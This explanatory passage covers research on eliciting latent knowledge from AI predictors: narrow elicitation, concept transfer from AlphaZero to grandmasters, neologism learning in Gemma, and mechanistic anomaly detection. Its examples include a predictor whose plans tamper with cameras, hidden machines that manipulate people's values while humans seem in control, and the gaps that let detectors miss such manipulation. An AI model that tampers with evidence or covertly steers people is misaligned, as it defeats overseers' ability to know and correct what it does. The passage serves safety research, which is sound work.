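Suppose the predictors span a thousandfold range of sizes and the translator's length in bits rises eightfold over that range, so that α ≈ 0.3. If the measured lengths at the two ends could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the true rise could be anywhere from about 3.5-fold to 18-fold, and α anywhere from 0.18 to 0.42. With the invented starting lengths from earlier, where a simulator is 100 times as long as the translator for a predictor of 10⁹ parameters, the translator would become longer than the simulator somewhere between 6 × 10¹³ and 10²⁰ parameters.

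An experiment of this size therefore couldn't locate the crossing. But it could easily show whether the resources needed for translation stay flat or grow in proportion to the predictor, which would mean a thousandfold rise over the same range. The result would cover only facts the researchers can check. As predictors grow, their representations of undetectable thefts may become harder to translate at a faster rate than anything in the test.

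## What can be done where no human concept fits

Even a perfect direct translator can report only what human concepts can express. The correspondence c, which maps the predictor's histories to human ones, discards everything else. In one of Christiano's examples, a model represents bacteria, but people have no concept of them. The bacteria are translated only as Alice being sick, and to people sickness comes and goes unpredictably. If people had no concept of sickness either, her cough would seem random to them.

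In a more worrying example from the same 2021 discussion, a model's plan involves building tiny machines that people have no concept of. Once c has left out the machines, people seem to be in charge, but the machines could easily overpower them, and computers made of such machines are controlling events. A translator that is working correctly may therefore answer yes to the question "Are we in control?"

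### Judging events by their consequences

Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it is probably manageable. He argues that events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences that people can understand. If machines that people can't understand injure someone, a translator can report the injury without mentioning the machines.

Machines that change what people want are harder to deal with. They might slightly alter when neurons fire, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. Each firing looks random, but random events shouldn't systematically favor paperclips. A model that uses the machines for this purpose, or could prevent it, has to represent that bias in some form. People could then learn that something is pushing them toward paperclips without learning how it works.

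The argument relies on the model because people would struggle to find a small bias themselves. They would have to think of counting paperclips, and they might need many choices to notice the effect. Suppose someone makes 1,000 choices that should be like fair coin flips, and the machines raise the chance of the option that favors paperclips to 60%. The expected count is 600 instead of 500, and chance alone would typically move it by only about 16. With a 51% chance, the excess reaches four times the typical variation only after about 40,000 choices.

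One objection is that the model may represent the machines but not their effects decades later. Christiano replies that a model can't use the machines to cause long-term trouble without some abstract reasoning about the long term, and people could ask for a translation of that reasoning. If the reasoning happens inside computers made of the machines, the model must either simulate those computers or reason about why they choose well, and a translator could work from either the simulation or the reasoning.

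This covers only harm that someone is trying to cause. If a model builds the machines to filter the air and never represents their effect on neurons, it has no latent knowledge of that effect to report. Christiano's conclusion also assumes that people's own AI is about as capable as any AI working against them.

### Why mundane questions may be enough

Christiano and colleagues develop a similar idea in the Alignment Research Center's report. They aim for "narrow elicitation", which means getting answers to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what is happening. They think there is a good chance that this is enough to use powerful AI safely. In their view, something has already gone wrong if it becomes unclear whether people are alive or healthy, and if AI keeps people safe and gives them time to become wiser, they can leave the hard questions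 to their future selves.

The questions are mostly about why things look normal. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he answers "7" because tiny machines influenced one of his neurons. People had no explanation for his choice beyond chance, so the reporter may answer that it was chance. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob answers "Paris", people assume that he learned it at some point. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and worked out the answer, the reporter must not say that he learned it, though it doesn't have to describe the machine.

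The same approach gives some guidance when a human concept is inaccurate. Suppose people attribute flu to miasma, or bad air, while the predictor represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill from a virus after a party, the reporter can answer that there was miasma, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If a poisoner had targeted the guests instead, that answer would be wrong. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries here are fuzzy because the concept is poor.

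Mundane questions might even help judge plans with effects far in the future. A person could compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow and choose which one to trust with later decisions, preferring, say, one who has eaten to one who has missed a meal. The AI predicts whom that version would choose, and so on through a long chain. It then takes the action that the last person in the chain would rate highest. Each person only has to judge the near future. The AI mainly has to keep people safe and able to act on whatever they decide, and it doesn't need to predict the last person's values in detail.

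Small errors could add up. If each step had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lasting mistake, a chain of 1,000 steps would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding one. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already take this risk, since they make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow.

### Manipulation that looks like ordinary life

A more serious difficulty is that someone could change a person's values without anything looking wrong on any particular day. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second ad to show someone, who decides five years later to spend their life making paperclips. Narrow elicitation doesn't detect this because it can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons the viewer doesn't understand. There is also only one ad, so there is no long series of events to check for bias.

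Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing possible worlds instead. Before watching, the viewer has no strong preference among the many ads they might see. In almost all of the resulting worlds, the viewer later thinks that filling the world with paperclips would be bad. In the world with the marketer's ad, they think otherwise, which is a reason to distrust that conclusion even if nobody can explain how the ad works.

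This requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened if it or an opponent had acted differently, and a solution to narrow elicitation might not provide those answers. The average can also mislead, because if most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, their sanity in ordinary air would be the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions similar to the ones people are adapted to. They consider the whole approach a best guess that needs much more work.

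The ad has a consequence that people understand, as Christiano's argument requires. But they may not see it until years later, and they may recognize it as harm only by comparing their lives with how they might otherwise have gone.

### Teaching people the model's concept

Another approach is to teach people the concept they lack. Imitative generalization would do this by searching for changes to the human world-model that improve its predictions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught with examples instead, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue.

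To find concepts, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones from the same search. They assumed that a concept is a direction v in the network's activations, and that the preferred continuation has more of it at every step. They then looked for the v that solves

minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the better and worse continuations, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimizing it favors directions with few nonzero entries. Because v = 0 satisfies every inequality, a useful solution also has to exclude it. When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

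Most directions found this way are familiar or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They began with positions where two AlphaZero versions of somewhat different strength disagreed about the best move, which favors ideas learned late in training. Then they tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time, trained it on some examples of the concept, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

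The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. A concept passed if directions taken from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the same number taken from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. Because the filter only compares games, it could let through an idea that grandmasters know but rarely use.

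Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them in its acknowledgements as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

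| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The weakness later allows a queen sacrifice. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying and two afterward.

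Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. The usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for these counts, so the result is less certain than reported.

The paper's main text also describes no comparison group. When Schut and colleagues taught concepts to an earlier version of AlphaZero, they checked that examples of a concept taught it more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. They report no such check for the grandmasters, who may have learned only to look for stranger moves. They mention this possibility but think players this strong already look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

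Even if the grandmasters did learn to use the concepts, they were never given labels or definitions for them, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions of the concepts may not capture everything. The owner of the vault might likewise learn to recognize a kind of plan without being able to say what it does to the diamond. But the grandmasters could check their answer to every puzzle against AlphaZero's move. To learn about undetectable thefts from examples, the owner would need a trustworthy source to identify which examples were thefts.

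### Coining words for model concepts

Schut and colleagues note that a truly new concept may need a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should create such words, or neologisms, for concepts that people and models don't share. A new word is shorter than a description and can be combined with other words. An unfamiliar word also reminds researchers to check what a part of the network tracks. If they call it a "sentiment neuron", they may assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.

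A language model represents each word or piece of a word in its input by a list of numbers, called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word, put it in requests, and adjust only its embedding until the model prefers responses that fit the intended concept. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

Researchers first taught a Gemma model a word for each of two human concepts. One word made the model follow instructions about length more often. The other made its answers more varied in a game where it had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without that word, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number.

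A third word stood for a concept of the model's own. Gemma wrote several responses to each question and scored them, and Hewitt and colleagues trained the word's embedding to favor the highest-scoring ones. When asked for "extremely good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma wrote answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. Its answers to the same request with "extremely not good" averaged 3.2 and included refusals. The word lets people ask for what Gemma rates highly, but they still have to work out what that is from the responses. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept isn't the same as understanding it.

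In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple kinds of answer on Gemma-3-4B-IT, then gave the model a questionnaire about what each word meant. Another model summarized Gemma's replies about each word as an instruction. To test the instruction, they used it in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They also tried single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each method closed.

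| Intended kind of answer | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions usually worked well, although Gemma's training hadn't included any descriptions of the words. But a description can work without helping a person. One synonym Gemma gave for the one-sentence word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief". The test checks only whether a model can use the text, which is also a weakness of the reconstruction score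 for natural language autoencoders.

People also already have words for all seven concepts. A harder concept described answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time when shown five examples, and 67% of the time when given a new word for the concept that was trained together with words for "short" and "numerical". People can now request this property, but they can't learn from the experiment what makes those answers more probable.

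Later researchers have also used new words to control how models behave. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) treats them as a substitute for further training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives a word its meaning by training the model to answer questions about an unwanted trait. The word then serves as the entire system prompt during training that could teach the trait, so that the model associates the trait with the word. Developers delete the word before release, which makes the trait hard to trigger. The method could be useful even if nobody fully understands what the word means to the model.

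In the vault case, someone would first need examples that separate the hidden concept from everything else. If the owner could already sort plans by whether they involve the tiny machines, a new word would let them ask for plans without the machines, but it wouldn't tell them whether the machines were dangerous.

### Flagging an unfamiliar mechanism

The owner might not need the concept if they could detect when the diamond looks safe for an unusual reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposed a way to do this. The developers collect cases in which they are confident that nobody tampered with the cameras. They look for an explanation in terms of the predictor's computation for why it forecasts a diamond on screen in those cases. For a new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast, and flag the plan if it doesn't.

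Suppose ten cameras watch the pedestal. In the trusted cases, one internal variable explains why they all show a diamond. Under a new plan, this variable has a value that normally goes with an empty pedestal, so each camera would have a 1 in 100 chance of showing a diamond by mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of all ten cameras showing a diamond would be 1 in 10²⁰. The predictor forecasts that all ten will show one, so something else must be making the cameras agree.

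The explanation can refer to activations by their position in the network, so nobody has to know that the variable represents a diamond or that the "something else" is a thief. The developers only compare the explanation with what happens in the new case. This avoids the search for c and fits the aim of narrow elicitation, which is to tell the ordinary story apart from every other one.

The method needs a precise account of what counts as a reason, which the 2021 report lacked. The Alignment Research Center has tried to provide one with heuristic arguments, which use a network's structure to estimate how it will behave, without proving it. Erik Jenner and collaborators proposed complementing this work with experiments, in which they would build detectors and test them on gradually harder benchmarks without first settling on a definition.

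One such experiment, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), used models like those built by Mallen and colleagues, which were trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. The researchers trained many detectors on activations from trusted cases, then used them to flag new cases that looked substantially different. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none did on all of them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* concludes that these techniques may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. The detectors measure how unusual a model's activations are, which is only a rough substitute for comparing reasons. On this evidence, a developer in 2026 could use the detectors to choose cases for closer inspection, but not to approve a dangerous plan.

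An alarm doesn't show whether the unusual mechanism is harmful. A new lock or different lighting might also make the diamond look safe in a way the old explanation doesn't cover. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 involves tampering, and a detector flags 95% of those plans and 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 1 alarm in 54 would then involve tampering, and the owner might have no concept that helps tell which one.

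No alarm means only that the new case resembles the trusted ones. If tiny machines were already influencing people's neurons when the developers collected those cases, the detector would treat their influence as normal. It might also miss the paperclip ad, which could change a person's mind the same way any other ad does.
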